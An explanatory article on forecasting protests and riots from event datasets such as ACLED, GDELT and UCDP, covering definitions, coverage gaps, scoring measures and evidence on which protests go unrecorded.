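# Forecasting protest and civil unrest from event data: base rates, uneven coverage and transfer between regions

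## What an unrest forecast is and what it is built from

Forecasting civil unrest means estimating in advance how likely protests or riots are in a given place over a given period. *A Survey on Societal Event Forecasting with Deep Learning* (Deng and Ning, 2021) lists investors, suppliers and people who allocate public resources among those who want such estimates. Forecasters nearly always work from an event dataset, a table in which each row is one past event with a date, a place, a type and a source. The survey lists sixteen of these datasets, most of them compiled from news reports. Forecasters look for patterns in the old rows and later check their forecasts against the new ones. They are therefore predicting what a future version of the dataset will contain, and an "unrest event" is a protest or riot as the dataset's makers define it.

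### Fixing the question

The forecast "there is a 30 percent chance of at least one riot in country X next month" leaves room for two people to look back on the month and disagree about whether a riot occurred.

Event datasets can differ in what they count as a riot. ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data), an organisation that records political violence and demonstrations worldwide, defines a protest as an in-person public demonstration by three or more people who do not use violence themselves, even if others use it against them. It defines a riot as an event in which three or more demonstrators or members of a mob commit violent or destructive acts. This includes vigilante mobs and demonstrators who block a road with barricades or burning tyres. CAMEO, the coding scheme behind several machine-generated datasets, has a separate code for blocking a passage. *14: Protest* (Parus Analytics)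 illustrates that code with French paper workers who closed a bridge over the Rhine by dumping sawdust on the roadway. Under ACLED's definition, the same event could well count as a riot. CAMEO also classes strikes as protest, whereas ACLED leaves them out unless they are accompanied by a demonstration. Datasets can also differ in which targets they include. The *Mass Mobilization Data Project Codebook and User's Manual* (Clark and Regan, 2015) covers protests against governments, while ACLED also counts those against businesses.

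Armed conflict is also a separate category. ACLED counts an event as a battle only if it involves two organised armed groups, but it doesn't require any deaths. Conflict and unrest are easy to confuse because the same organisations often publish data on both. For example, the forecasting tool described on ACLED's *Conflict data* page predicts the number of "political violence" events in every country for the next six four-week periods, and ACLED's definition of political violence excludes ordinary peaceful marches.

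Datasets also differ in the size of event they record. ACLED requires at least three participants. The Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC), which covers the United States, has no minimum and includes lone protesters. *The Major Episodes of Contention (MEC) data project* (Chenoweth and Kang) includes only episodes that lasted more than a week and drew at least a thousand participants, and lists 2,734 worldwide from 1955 to 2018. Carnegie Endowment's *Global Protest Tracker*, which follows "significant" antigovernment protests, had just over a hundred for the twelve months to September 2026. ACLED held nearly two million events of all types when *Socio-political Events of Conflict and Unrest* (Olsen, Simon and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the field.

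A forecaster can set a size threshold, such as a protest of at least 100 people, but the data may not support it. According to ACLED (2026), a language model has sorted each protest and riot into one of five size bands since July 2026, and events whose source gave no size are labelled "small", meaning 20 to 99 people. A march of thousands would therefore fall below the threshold if the source gave no size. ACLED reasons that the press usually gives a size for big crowds, which is plausible, but it also notes that the reporting of crowd sizes varies between regions.

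Place and time are mostly simpler, but they still require coding rules. ACLED files events in Somaliland under Somalia, and when a report gives only January as the date, the coder enters the middle of the month. Each row covers one place on one day, so a five-day occupation with activity reported daily counts as five events. A common way to handle these complications is to count events by country-month, that is, one country in one month.

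*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a standing test of forecasting systems, shows what a fully specified question looks like. It generates questions from ACLED by template, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) prints the wording. One example, in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), is whether Sri Lanka would have more "Protests" in the 30 days before a given date than its 30-day average over the 360 days preceding 9 November 2025. The answer depended on the window, and was no for 16 November and 9 December but yes for 7 February 2026. The window also affected the difficulty, since about 23 of the 30 days in the first one had already passed by 9 November.

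A forecast also needs a specified source for deciding the outcome, and carelessness about this does the most damage. For 2018 the Kyrgyz interior ministry listed 552 protests, while researchers working on Oxus Society's *Mapping Patterns of Dissent in Eurasia* could confirm 107. A forecast of "more than 200 protests in Kyrgyzstan" would have been right by the ministry's list but wrong by the researchers' count. Even a named source can change after the forecast is written. Good Judgment's *Between 20 June 2025 and 20 October 2025, how many total fatalities* (2025), a public forecasting question about deaths in Libya, gave step-by-step instructions for finding the answer on ACLED's website. In August ACLED changed its site and access rules, and Good Judgment had to switch to weekly totals that included a few days outside the original dates. Data can also be revised. Karger and colleagues settle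 their questions by the latest available version of a dataset, so a late correction can reverse an outcome.

A forecast about country X that is specific enough to be proved wrong might read: "ACLED, as downloaded on 28 February 2027, will list at least one event of type 'Riots' in country X dated 1 to 31 January 2027."

### From the street to the table

Suppose two hundred people march on a district office over a broken water supply. For the march to appear in an event dataset, a reporter has to be there or hear about it from a witness, and an editor has to think the story is worth running. The outlet has to be one that the dataset's makers read, or one that a news archive such as Factiva or LexisNexis carries. Then a person or a program has to pick out the report and record it as a row in the dataset.

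Demarest and Langer (2019), in *How Events Enter (or Not) Data Sets*, trace how events get into data sets and distinguish two kinds of error. An event may be left out, or it may be recorded with the wrong details, such as a crowd size inflated by the organisers or understated by the police. Events are not left out at random, because editors prefer protests that are large, violent or involve well-known people, and international outlets are more selective than local ones.

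Coders also miss events. Demarest and Langer cite a study of four Western European countries in which pairs of coders worked through the same newspapers. Only about 60 percent of the protests were recorded by both coders in a pair; a follow-up project raised this to about 70 percent. To limit such losses, ACLED's researchers check fixed lists of sources every week. According to ACLED (2023), each week's data then go through three rounds of human review before publication and are revised later as better information becomes available. Coding rules also affect the counts. If a peaceful protest turns into clashes with the police on the same day, ACLED records one riot and no protest, so a month in which demonstrations turn violent can show a fall in protests.

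ACLED is a human-coded dataset, meaning that people read the reports and fill in the rows. In machine-coded datasets such as GDELT and ICEWS, software does this, traditionally by matching the words of a news story against long dictionaries of actors and verbs. POLECAT is a newer machine-coded dataset, intended to succeed ICEWS. According to Parus Analytics' *Automated Coding Papers* page, POLECAT's software replaces most of the dictionary work with examples labelled by experts and processes millions of reports in several languages.

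Programs code events quickly and cheaply, without the errors that come from boredom, but they also pick up many irrelevant reports. In one early test that Demarest and Langer cite, a program found 93 percent of the relevant events, as well as human coders did, but only 23 percent of what it picked out was relevant. Sports reports are often picked up by mistake. Programs also tend to enter the same event several times when several outlets cover it, and Olsen and colleagues add that they overcount by accepting uncorroborated news. Olsen and colleagues also find that political scientists use a hand-coded dataset if one covers their question and a machine-coded one if not. Some datasets combine the two methods. For the Mass Mobilization in Autocracies Database, software filters the articles before people code them, which halves the coders' work but loses 10 percent of the relevant articles.

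### The simplest forecasting model

Deng and Ning set the task out in general form. For each place there are static features, which change slowly if at all (population, say), and dynamic features, which the forecaster updates every day, week or month, such as the number of recent protests. Write S for the first kind and X for the second. The forecaster then looks for a function f such that

f(S, X over the last k periods) → Y,

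where Y is 1 if the event occurs in the target period and 0 if it does not. The gap between the last data used and the target period is the lead time.

The simplest choice of f is logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. A computer chooses the weights that best fit past months whose outcomes are known. To test the model, the forecaster holds back the most recent years, estimates a probability for each month in them using only information available beforehand, and compares these estimates with the recorded outcomes. More elaborate models use a different f and more inputs. Hlatshwayo and Redl, for example, trained decision trees on hundreds of socioeconomic indicators to predict unrest a year ahead. *From Seasonality to Semantics* (2026) reports that their most robust predictors were food price inflation,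 mobile phone penetration and the history of previous unrest.

That last predictor suggests a baseline that needs no model, the persistence forecast, which assumes that the next period will resemble the last one. Imagine a country with riots in every month from January to June and none in the months before or after. Over that calendar year, a persistence forecast is right in ten months out of twelve. It is wrong in January, when the riots begin, and in July, when they have stopped. People would have wanted a warning for January, which researchers call the onset, meaning the start of unrest after a quiet period rather than its continuation. The definition must also specify how long the quiet lasts, and twelve months without a riot would be a reasonable choice. A persistence forecast misses every onset by construction, so a model can look accurate across all months while doing little more than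 repeating the last period.

### Scoring the alarms

The forecaster turns probabilities into warnings by picking a cut-off and raising an alarm whenever the probability exceeds it. Here is an invented record of 100 country-months.

| | Riot recorded | No riot recorded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| No alarm | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of alarms that were right, here 15 of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of events that an alarm preceded, here 15 of 20, or 0.75. The 23 and 93 percent given above for the coding program are the same two measures, applied to news reports. Lowering the cut-off usually raises recall and lowers precision. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here gives 0.67. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, so raising an alarm every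 month doesn't produce a good F1 when events are rare. Plain accuracy is a poor guide because a forecaster who never raised an alarm would have been right in 80 of the 100 months, compared with 85 for the forecasts here.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen month with an event received a higher probability than a randomly chosen month without one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The 20 riot months and 80 quiet months in the table form 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs. If the forecaster had issued only alarms and no finer probabilities, the riot month would have the alarm and the quiet month would not in 1,050 pairs, and another 500 would be ties. The AUC would then be (1,050 + 250) ÷ 1,600, or 0.81.

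A forecaster can have a good AUC and very poor precision. Suppose the same forecaster covers a calmer region, where riots occur in 20 country-months out of 1,000, and it still flags three quarters of the riot months and one in eight quiet months. Its AUC remains 0.81, but it now raises about 120 false alarms and 15 true ones, so precision drops from 60 percent to about 11 percent.

Neither AUC nor F1 measures whether events given a 30 percent probability happen about 30 percent of the time. To take this into account, forecasters often use the Brier score, which Karger and colleagues define as the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

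### Two meanings of "global South bias"

The columns of the table above show whether a riot was recorded, and how far the records differ from what happened depends a good deal on the country. "Global South" is a loose term for the poorer and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. It doesn't strictly follow latitude, since it includes India, which is north of the equator, and excludes Australia, which is south of it. A "global South bias" in conflict data may mean either of two things.

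Demarest and Langer observe that many newer datasets concentrate on the "developing world". Some are named for the region they cover, such as the Social Conflict in Africa Database, and the first seven versions of ACLED covered only African states. Such datasets record a great deal of unrest in poor countries partly because their makers looked for it there.

The other bias is that reporting from those countries is thin. International news in English may cover them too sparsely, and Demarest and Langer point out that machine coding relies heavily on such news. As a result, the table shows too little unrest. The two biases push the counts in opposite directions, and one dataset can have both. It may be designed to cover only Africa, for example, and still miss most of what happens there. Correcting one bias doesn't correct the other, because adding European countries to the table doesn't add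 a march in Chad that went unreported.

### What a zero can mean

An event dataset contains no rows for quiet months, so zeros appear only when an analyst counts the rows for each country-month and finds none. A zero can mean that nothing happened, or that there was a riot but no outlet reported it, the coder left it out, or it has not yet been added to the dataset. It can also mean that the dataset did not cover that country that year. ACLED's deaths column is ambiguous in the same way, because its coders enter 0 both when nobody died and when the source gives no information about deaths.

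ACLED's African data nominally begin in 1997, but coverage is sparse before 2002, so low counts in the late 1990s are weak evidence of calm. As a check, *The Dispossessed* (2026), a study of land deals and unrest in Africa, repeats its main analysis without deals whose negotiations began before 2003.

The detection probability is the chance that an event gets into the dataset. The lower it is, the weaker a recorded zero is as evidence that no riots happened. If each riot has a one in five chance of being recorded, independently of the others, a month with three riots will show a zero about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). If the chance is nine in ten, the same month will show a zero one time in a thousand.

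## Choosing a dataset and checking which places and years it covers

Some zeros are uninformative because nobody was collecting data on that country at the time. An analyst can find and discard these by looking up when a dataset's coverage starts and stops. These dates differ a good deal between the main sources of protest data.

| Dataset | Places | First year | What counts as unrest | Languages of the sources | Updates and status |
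|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACLED | Whole world | 1997 to 2021, depending on the country | Protests and riots by three or more people | More than 75 | Weekly |
| GDELT | Whole world | 1979 | Any report that software codes as protest under CAMEO | 65 machine-translated since 2015, plus English | Every 15 minutes |
| ICEWS | Whole world | 1995 | As GDELT | Mainly English | Ended in 2023 |
| POLECAT | Whole world | 2018 | Protest category of PLOVER, a newer scheme than CAMEO | Seven | Weekly files; successor to ICEWS |
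| SCAD (Social Conflict in Africa Database) | Africa; later also Mexico, Central America and the Caribbean | 1990 | Demonstrations, riots and strikes | English | Data stop in 2017 |
| Mass Mobilization project | 162 countries | 1990 | 50 or more people making a demand of the government | English | Data stop in 2020 |
| Mass Mobilization in Autocracies Database | Autocracies | 2003 | Political gatherings of 25 or more people | English | New versions at intervals |
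| Carnegie Endowment's tracker | Whole world | 2017 | "Significant" antigovernment protests | – | Last updated 9 September 2026 |

ICEWS, SCAD and the Mass Mobilization project have ended, so forecasters can't use them to check forecasts about next month, but they are still useful for history. ACLED's record for Peru begins in 2018, so estimating how often Peruvians protested in the 1990s requires the Mass Mobilization project or ICEWS. The old counts can't simply be joined to the new ones, partly because ACLED includes protests of three or more people, while the Mass Mobilization project includes only those of at least 50.

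The projects also use different sources. According to the *MM codebook*, the Mass Mobilization coders searched LexisNexis one country and one year at a time for the terms "protest", "demonstration", "riot" and "mass mobilization". They began with four newspapers: the New York Times, the Washington Post, the Christian Science Monitor and the Times of London, plus the Jerusalem Post for the Middle East and North Africa. If these returned more than 100 articles, the coders worked from them, so in those cases a protest was recorded only if one of these English-language papers reported it. ACLED's head of global data collection, Hart (2025), reports in *Assessing Challenges* that the project now uses over 3,000 sources in some 80 languages.

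Carnegie's tracker has one row for each wave of protests and lists what triggered it. For Angola in June 2023, the trigger is a cut in fuel subsidies that nearly doubled the price of fuel. The tracker is useful for learning what sets off large protests, but a forecaster can't get a monthly rate of ordinary unrest from it. Afghanistan, for example, has only seven entries since 2017.

### Is GDELT an English-language source?

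The GDELT Project's *GDELT 2.0* announcement introduced machine translation from 65 languages, and *The Datasets of GDELT as of February 2016* (GDELT Project, 2016) dates the resulting event database from February 2015. Some researchers describe GDELT as mainly English, which has been out of date for new records since then but is fair for many of the older records, which go back to 1979. Someone who counts protests in Brazil across February 2015 may find a rise caused by the start of machine translation from Portuguese.

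The GDELT Project's *Watching Our World Unfold* reports that these 65 languages account for 98.4 percent of the non-English news that GDELT monitors each day. That percentage leaves out local radio stations and newspapers that GDELT does not monitor, so coverage of rural Chad could be poor even if the figure were 100 percent.

GDELT's locations are also unreliable. When a story names a country but no town, the software assigns the event to the country's midpoint. In 2014 the data-journalism site FiveThirtyEight used GDELT to report an unusually high kidnapping rate in Nigeria's Federal Capital Territory, which lies near the middle of the country, and later admitted that the finding was wrong. Counting by country avoids this error but doesn't remove duplicate entries.

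A separate product, GDELT Cloud, offers records of protests and riots that software generates from clusters of news stories. The records are modelled on ACLED's codebook, but they aren't ACLED data, so they can't be used to settle a forecast that names ACLED as its source.

### Why UCDP's data cannot supply protest counts

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) publishes the widely used Georeferenced Event Dataset (GED). People looking for "conflict data" often find it alongside ACLED, but it records only lethal organised violence. *Measurement Sophistry*, by UCDP's director, Öberg (2025), describes the three kinds it covers. State-based conflict is fighting between a government and an organised opponent over territory or over who governs. Non-state conflict is fighting between organised non-government groups, such as militias or drug cartels. One-sided violence is the intentional killing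 of unarmed civilians by an organised actor. For all three, UCDP includes the violence only if it kills at least 25 people in a calendar year.

Peaceful marches and riots in which people only break windows do not meet these criteria. Most deadly riots don't either, because a spontaneous crowd is not an organised actor. If soldiers shot dozens of demonstrators, the GED could record the killings as one-sided violence, but it would have no rows for marches that week at which nobody died. A zero in the GED is therefore almost no evidence about whether people protested. UCDP also publishes a monthly set of candidate events before the annual release, some of which are left out of the final version. This set has the same limits. Either dataset can be a useful input to an unrest model, since a nearby war may affect how people protest, but neither is suitable as the outcome to forecast.

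### When ACLED's coverage begins

ACLED is the only human-coded dataset in the table with both worldwide coverage and weekly updates, so many forecasters use it. However, its worldwide coverage is recent. ACLED's *Country/time-period coverage* has 243 entries, which are grouped below by start date.

| Coverage starts in January | Places added | Places covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Mainland Africa except South Sudan; Madagascar | 48 |
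| 2010 | Pakistan, Bangladesh, Nepal, Sri Lanka, Myanmar, Thailand, Laos, Cambodia, Vietnam | 57 |
| 2011 | South Sudan | 58 |
| 2015 | Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Yemen | 61 |
| 2016 | India, the Philippines and 11 places in the Middle East | 74 |
| 2017 | Afghanistan, Syria, United Arab Emirates | 77 |
| 2018 | Latin America and the Caribbean, East and Central Asia, the Caucasus, Russia, Ukraine, the Balkans, Malaysia and others | 160 |
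| 2020 | The rest of Europe, the United States, and small states in Asia and Africa | 211 |
| 2021 | Canada, Oceania, Antarctica and one French territory | 243 |

Within Asia, coverage starts in 2018 only for East Asia, Central Asia and the Caucasus, so the common shorthand "Asia from 2018" is wrong for the rest of the continent. Bangladesh, for example, has data from 2010, eight years earlier than Japan. In Europe, coverage starts in 2018 for Greece and Serbia but in 2020 for France and Germany.

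ACLED's January 2021 coverage list is out of date. It gives start years of 1997 for South Sudan and 2016 for the United Arab Emirates, while the current list gives 2011 and 2017. It also omits the United States, Canada, Oceania and a number of small states. The South Sudan error is the most serious because the country became independent only in July 2011. An analyst who built a table from the old list and filled the blanks with zeros would record no events in South Sudan for the 168 months from 1997 to 2010, a period that included a civil war.

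Adding up all the rows by year shows a rise in global unrest whether or not there was one. Suppose every place on the list had exactly ten protests every year and ACLED recorded all of them from the month its coverage began. The world total would be 480 in 1997 and 770 in 2017, then jump to 1,600 in 2018 and reach 2,430 in 2021. Protest would appear to have grown fivefold, and to have more than doubled in a single year, even though the actual number of protests stayed the same. A model with the calendar year as an input would learn this trend and extend it.

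The size of each jump depends on which places are added. The list includes some with no inhabitants, such as Heard Island. The last expansion, announced in ACLED (2022), added more than 30 countries and territories but only a little over 3,000 events, in a dataset of 1.3 million. Adding the United States and Western Europe had a much larger effect, and could also change averages. If people in those countries protest often and mostly peacefully, the worldwide share of demonstrations that turn violent would drop in January 2020 even if no country had become calmer.

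One remedy is to choose the countries first and use only the years in which ACLED covered all of them. ACLED notes that people comparing regions often leave out everything before 2018, because its data for nearly all regions go back that far. A 2018 start works for comparing Brazil with Kenya, but anything that includes France or the United States has to start in 2020, and a world total in 2021. Starting later shortens the record. January 2021 to November 2026 is 71 months, and a country that has a serious riot once every five years may have had one in that time, or none.

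### Breaks inside a country's series

Coverage can also change long after it has begun. ACLED keeps a public list of the changes it knows about, and some are large.

In June 2025 ACLED lost a partner in Benin that had contributed to about 65 percent of its events there, especially in the northern departments of Alibori, Atacora and Borgou. It is still looking for alternatives. In March 2025, because of cuts at USAID, the American aid agency, it lost a partner that had contributed to about 20 percent of its Nigerian events. ACLED replaced that partner with local networks and in March 2026 published the events they had collected for March to September 2025. It now lists that gap as filled. A Nigerian file downloaded in the summer of 2025 may therefore show a dip that does not appear in a fresh download of the same months.

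In Somalia, ACLED stopped receiving one partner's data in September 2024, then added a local network in June 2025 that raised the number of recorded weekly events by about 50 percent. ACLED has not added the network's reports for earlier months. If the true level of violence and unrest stayed the same, and a period in early 2025 had 100 recorded events, a comparable period a year later would have about 150. A persistence forecast made in June 2025 would have been too low because of the new source, even without any change in Somali politics.

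These percentages cover all event types, including battles and bombings, and ACLED gives no separate figures for protests. The effect on protest counts could be much smaller. In Benin, the missing partner was strongest in the north, where armed jihadist groups have been expanding, and a march in Cotonou on the southern coast is easier for the national press to cover. "Contributed to" also includes events that another source reported, some of which ACLED would have recorded anyway, so the share of events lost may be less than 65 percent even across all types. Comparing protest counts in each department before and after June 2025 would give a better estimate of the effect on protests.

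Adding past events to a dataset can widen a break in its coverage. A source that supplied about 25 percent of ACLED's events in the Democratic Republic of Congo went offline in November 2023. In December 2025 and March 2026, ACLED added about 70 events a month for January 2018 to October 2023 from the Kivu Security Tracker, a monitoring project in the east of the country. The tracker's later data are unavailable, so the additions made the older months more complete but also made the drop in November 2023 steeper.

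ACLED has a policy to prevent "artificial spikes", its term for jumps that come from adding a new source. Before adding a source that yields many events, its researchers are supposed to search the source's archive, first back to 2018 and later back to the start of coverage or of the source itself. For example, when ACLED added the Dutch newspaper AD in April 2025, it entered almost 1,000 events going back to January 2020. Searching the archive avoids a spike at the date the source is added, but until the second stage is done, an African series can still have one at 2018. Some sources, including the networks in Somalia and Ethiopia, have no archive.

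ACLED advises that no single control variable, such as the number of sources, will correct for differences in source coverage. One good local source can replace three national ones, so fewer sources may mean better coverage. ACLED also often adds a source because violence is already rising somewhere. The rise in violence then accounts for both the extra source and the extra events, so adjusting for the number of sources would remove part of a real increase.

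The losses of 2025 were part of a wider contraction. In ACLED's *The Raleigh Report* (2025), its founder Clionadh Raleigh wrote that the American government's spending freeze had led media and aid organisations around the world to close or cut back. She cited very early assessments of at least a 5 percent fall in reported conflict events worldwide, and wrote that shutdowns could in extreme cases erase half of the usual information from a country. She said the effects were heaviest in Africa and elsewhere in the global South, and that other outlets were less likely to fill the gap in Central Asia. The estimate dates from March 2025, before the Benin loss and before most of the replacement networks. Eight months later, Hart still described sources declining in some regions, which he attributed to funding, crackdowns on independent reporting and a shift to social media.

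### The dispute over sources and definitions

Researchers at ACLED and UCDP have disagreed in print about whether to keep adding sources, which causes breaks like these, or to keep the rules and sources fixed. In 2023 Raleigh, Roudabeh Kishi and Andrew Linke compared ACLED with the GED, GDELT and ICEWS. They argued that a dataset should define political violence broadly and draw on local sources in local languages, because narrow definitions and the international press leave out much of what happens. They saw little merit in a fixed list of sources, because what it captures still changes as newspapers open, close or cover a country less.

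Öberg replied that the three couldn't measure accuracy, because that requires something close to a true record of events and they had used their own dataset as the standard. He also rejected the idea that a broader definition is more valid. Someone studying civil war gets a worse measure if the data include every other kind of violence. And if the definition changes as violence changes, the counts can't show a trend.

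Several of Öberg's corrections are about numbers. Raleigh and her co-authors had opened with Mexico in 2021, where ACLED recorded 6,739 civilian deaths and, according to them, the GED recorded 28. Öberg pointed out that the 28 came from only one of UCDP's three categories. Across all three, UCDP recorded almost 19,000 deaths, over 18,000 of which it classed as "unknown" because the sources didn't show whether the dead were civilians or gang members. He calculated ACLED's total for the country at about 8,300, less than half of UCDP's, even though UCDP uses the narrower definition. Raleigh and her co-authors had also written that the GED omitted the Pokot militia in Kenya, but Öberg found nine conflicts involving the Pokot in it.

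The Philippines is a better example for ACLED's side. ACLED included killings in the government's war on drugs, most of which fall outside UCDP's categories, and Öberg accepts that a wider definition brings in such events. But Öberg and Yilmaz (2025) re-examined the disputed cases in *Measurement issues in conflict event data* and concluded that most of the differences came from secondary coding rules, standards for judging sources, and misrepresentations of UCDP's data in the 2023 article, rather than from sourcing or inclusion thresholds.

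All of these people were defending datasets they had helped to build. Öberg's numerical corrections are still hard to dismiss, because anyone can check them in UCDP's public data, but they don't show that UCDP's record is accurate. *The underreported death toll of wars* (Vesco, Randahl and colleagues, 2026), which includes a survey of UCDP's own coders, starts from the premise that the reports behind UCDP's death counts contain an unknown amount of bias.

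On protests, the two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Öberg agrees that small peaceful events need far more local sourcing than deadly battles do. He warns that local outlets are also more likely to be partisan, and he doubts that ACLED's sourcing is sufficient for its task, citing comparisons with observers on the ground. Neither point is a reason to prefer a fixed list of foreign newspapers. ACLED's approach is better for counting this month's protests. Öberg's objection is stronger for comparisons between this month and 2005, because ACLED's sources in the two periods may have little in common.

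### What to check before downloading

The checks below are mostly about ACLED, but several apply to any event dataset.

- Find out what the account gives access to. According to ACLED, people who register with a personal email address get aggregated data only. ACLED's *FAQ* describes these as weekly totals by province or equivalent region and by type of event. Research accounts also get individual events, but with a 12-month delay, so in December 2026 they end in December 2025.
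- Make sure the time units fit the question. Weekly totals do not divide neatly into months. ACLED also offers monthly totals by country through the Humanitarian Data Exchange, a public data site, but check that the file separates protests and riots from other events.
- Read the licence. ACLED's *Content Usage Terms*, dated July 2025, forbid training a machine-learning model in a way that creates a substitute for ACLED, and forbid products that compete with its own. ACLED runs a forecasting tool, so anyone planning to publish forecasts built on its data should ask first. The terms also forbid using the data to disparage ACLED, which could discourage people from publishing critical tests of it.
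- Look up the first year for every country and mark earlier months as missing, not zero. For users of the programming language R, the acledR documentation's *acled_countries* (2025) describes a ready-made table of start years. The year is enough, since every start date on ACLED's current list is in January.
- Check which filter picks out the events in the question. ACLED's "Riots" include mob violence, but its broader "Demonstrations" category leaves it out. A count of riots and a count of violent demonstrations can therefore differ a lot in a country where lynchings are common. ACLED introduced new event types in 2019, so the categories in an older paper may not match.
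- Search the list of known gaps for the country, then plot its monthly protest count and look for steps at those dates. Steps at other dates need an explanation too.
- Treat the latest weeks as provisional. Thurner and Kauermann (2026) studied how late African events enter ACLED's weekly releases and warn that the delays can bias short-term forecasts.
- Save the file with the date of download. ACLED sets no limit on how far back it revises events, so the same query may give a different answer next year.

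## Which protests go unrecorded, and where

A dataset may contain only a small and unrepresentative share of the protests that happened, even in the places and years it covers. Researchers estimate that share by comparing the dataset with a fuller record, such as the unusually good one that the South African police kept. In *Frequency and turmoil*, Alexander, Runciman and colleagues (2018) analysed 156,230 "crowd incidents" that the police logged between 1997 and 2013. These included sporting and social occasions, but after reading the notes on a large random sample, the researchers estimated that about 43 percent were protests, which is roughly 67,000, or eleven a day. According to iono.fm's *Easing the state of disaster may lift the lid on community protests*, the police recorded more than seven protests in 2012 and 2013 for every one in ACLED.

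Some of that gap comes from definitions, because ACLED leaves out strikes without a demonstration. Media reports were also especially poor at capturing strikes. The police log missed events too, and Alexander and colleagues consider it unreliable for 2007 to 2009, when the force had far fewer public order officers. Other fuller records also have gaps. Protests missing from both a dataset and the fuller record are not counted, so the dataset's share of recorded protests is usually higher than its share of all protests.

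### Size and violence

Most protests are small, and the press mostly ignores small ones. *Protest Event Analysis Meets Autocracy* (Göbel and Steinhardt, 2022) covers 3,107 protests by ten or more people in Guangzhou, Shanghai and Chongqing between January 2014 and May 2016. It draws on social media posts, dissident websites, Chinese news and the international press. The median protest had 30 participants, and only 4 percent had 500 or more.

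The international press covered 3 percent of these protests. The odds of international coverage (the chance of coverage divided by the chance of none) were about 14 times higher for a protest of at least 500 people than for an otherwise similar smaller one. Violence by protesters multiplied the odds by about four, and state coercion by about three. On social media, neither violence nor coercion made a clear difference, and large protests were slightly less likely to appear than small ones.

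Shaver, Kazis-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Expanding the Coverage of Conflict Event Datasets*, asked journalists how they choose what to cover. One said that news agencies photograph or film protests of as few as fifteen people, but want thousands before they write a story. The researchers then followed the Associated Press's coverage plans for a month in 2023. Of 65 planned items on protests and similar events, 25 were to have photos or video but no article, including one on a protest over Saudi Arabia's execution of two Bahraini men. A dataset compiled only from written articles would miss such events.

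Shaver and colleagues also searched photo and video archives for protests and riots in eleven countries and looked for each one in ACLED. They estimated that a violent event had a 43 percent chance of appearing in it and a non-violent event 26 percent. This difference makes unrest look more violent than it is. If a country had 1,000 protests, 100 of them violent, ACLED would record 43 violent protests and 234 peaceful ones at these rates, so the violent share would appear to be almost 16 percent instead of 10.

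Clarke's *Which protests count?* (2023) compares ACLED and SCAD with a dataset built from local sources, covering Egypt between January 2012 and July 2013. Both ACLED and SCAD overrepresented large, urban, violent and political events. The choice of data also changed the results of statistical models of when the state represses protests. A forecaster predicting crackdowns could therefore reach different conclusions depending on whether they used SCAD or the local data.

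But violent incidents can also go unrecorded. Shaver and colleagues hired seven freelance journalists in Mozambique, Pakistan, Peru, South Africa and Zimbabwe to log every incident of political violence or unrest they heard about, whether or not it was newsworthy. In three of the five countries, ACLED missed a larger share of the violent attacks than of the unrest. In Zimbabwe it missed at least two thirds of the attacks and about one third of the unrest, though the two journalists there reported only 31 incidents. One of the seven journalists said that most of the violence was happening in remote rural areas where even the victims weren't reporting it, which is a plausible explanation.

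### Distance from the capital

In *MMCHIVED*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Joo compiled records of protests in Chile and Venezuela from text and images on social media. They found many more protests in Venezuela than existing datasets contained, but only slightly more in Chile than ACLED did. The additional events were in small cities far from Caracas and Santiago.

The freelance journalists filled similar gaps. Nearly a third of the incidents they reported from Zimbabwe were in six districts where ACLED had recorded nothing over the same period. In Pakistan, two journalists reported 184 events in a month, and ACLED had missed 61 to 76 percent of them. Much of the missing violence was in Balochistan, a remote province. One of the journalists blamed the lack of news from there on strict army control and poor communications.

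Remote regions are not always the worst recorded, as Dollbaum (2021) found for Russia in *Protest Event Analysis Under Conditions of Limited Press Freedom*. He compared three datasets for March 2007 to March 2012. The Mass Mobilization in Autocracies Database, which relies on international news agencies, had 1,152 protests, while two datasets drawn from activist websites had 4,497 and 5,593. The two activist datasets ranked Russia's regions by number of protests in a similar order (a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 means identical rankings). The ranking from the agency data matched theirs much less closely, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.59.

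In most years the agencies reported a larger share of protests from Moscow and St Petersburg than the activists did. Over the whole period, the two cities accounted for 43 percent of the protests in the agency data, compared with 41 and 38 percent in the two activist datasets. This pattern changed in 2011, when demonstrations against election fraud spread from Moscow to the regions, so a correction for urban bias estimated from 2009 would have been wrong for 2011. Part of the change was real, because the median regional protest in one of the activist datasets doubled from 100 to 200 people, and more protests passed the agency dataset's minimum of 25.

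In the North Caucasus, far from Moscow, the bias was reversed. The agency dataset had 114 protests in six republics there, compared with 83 and 71 in the activist datasets, although it had far fewer in Russia as a whole. Dollbaum suggests that repression had left few activists there to file reports, while BBC Monitoring, one of the three agencies, was translating local news.

### The mobile-phone dispute

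News from a remote place also depends on whether witnesses can call anyone. Pierskalla and Hollenbach found more recorded violence in the parts of Africa that had mobile phone coverage. Phones might help armed groups organise, or they might only make the violence more likely to be reported.

Weidmann argued in 2016 that better reporting explained much of the pattern. As Demarest and Langer describe, he compared UCDP's Georeferenced Event Dataset, which used only media sources for the war in Afghanistan, with the American military's own log of the war, which WikiLeaks had published. Soldiers had compiled the log without relying on journalists, so it could include events the press had missed. Events in the log were significantly more likely to appear in UCDP's data if they happened where phones worked.

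Hollenbach and Pierskalla replied in 2017 with two kinds of test. In the first, they varied how severe an event had to be to count. Reporters are less likely to miss a massacre than a skirmish, so if phones only improve reporting, their apparent effect should shrink when the analysis includes only the deadliest events. In the second, they added simulated events for those the press had missed and checked how the result changed.

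Weidmann's evidence is more direct, but it comes from one war. The severity test works only if news of the deadliest events gets out even without phones, and the simulation's result depends on the assumed number of missing events. Both explanations could be true, in which case the disagreement is about how large each effect is.

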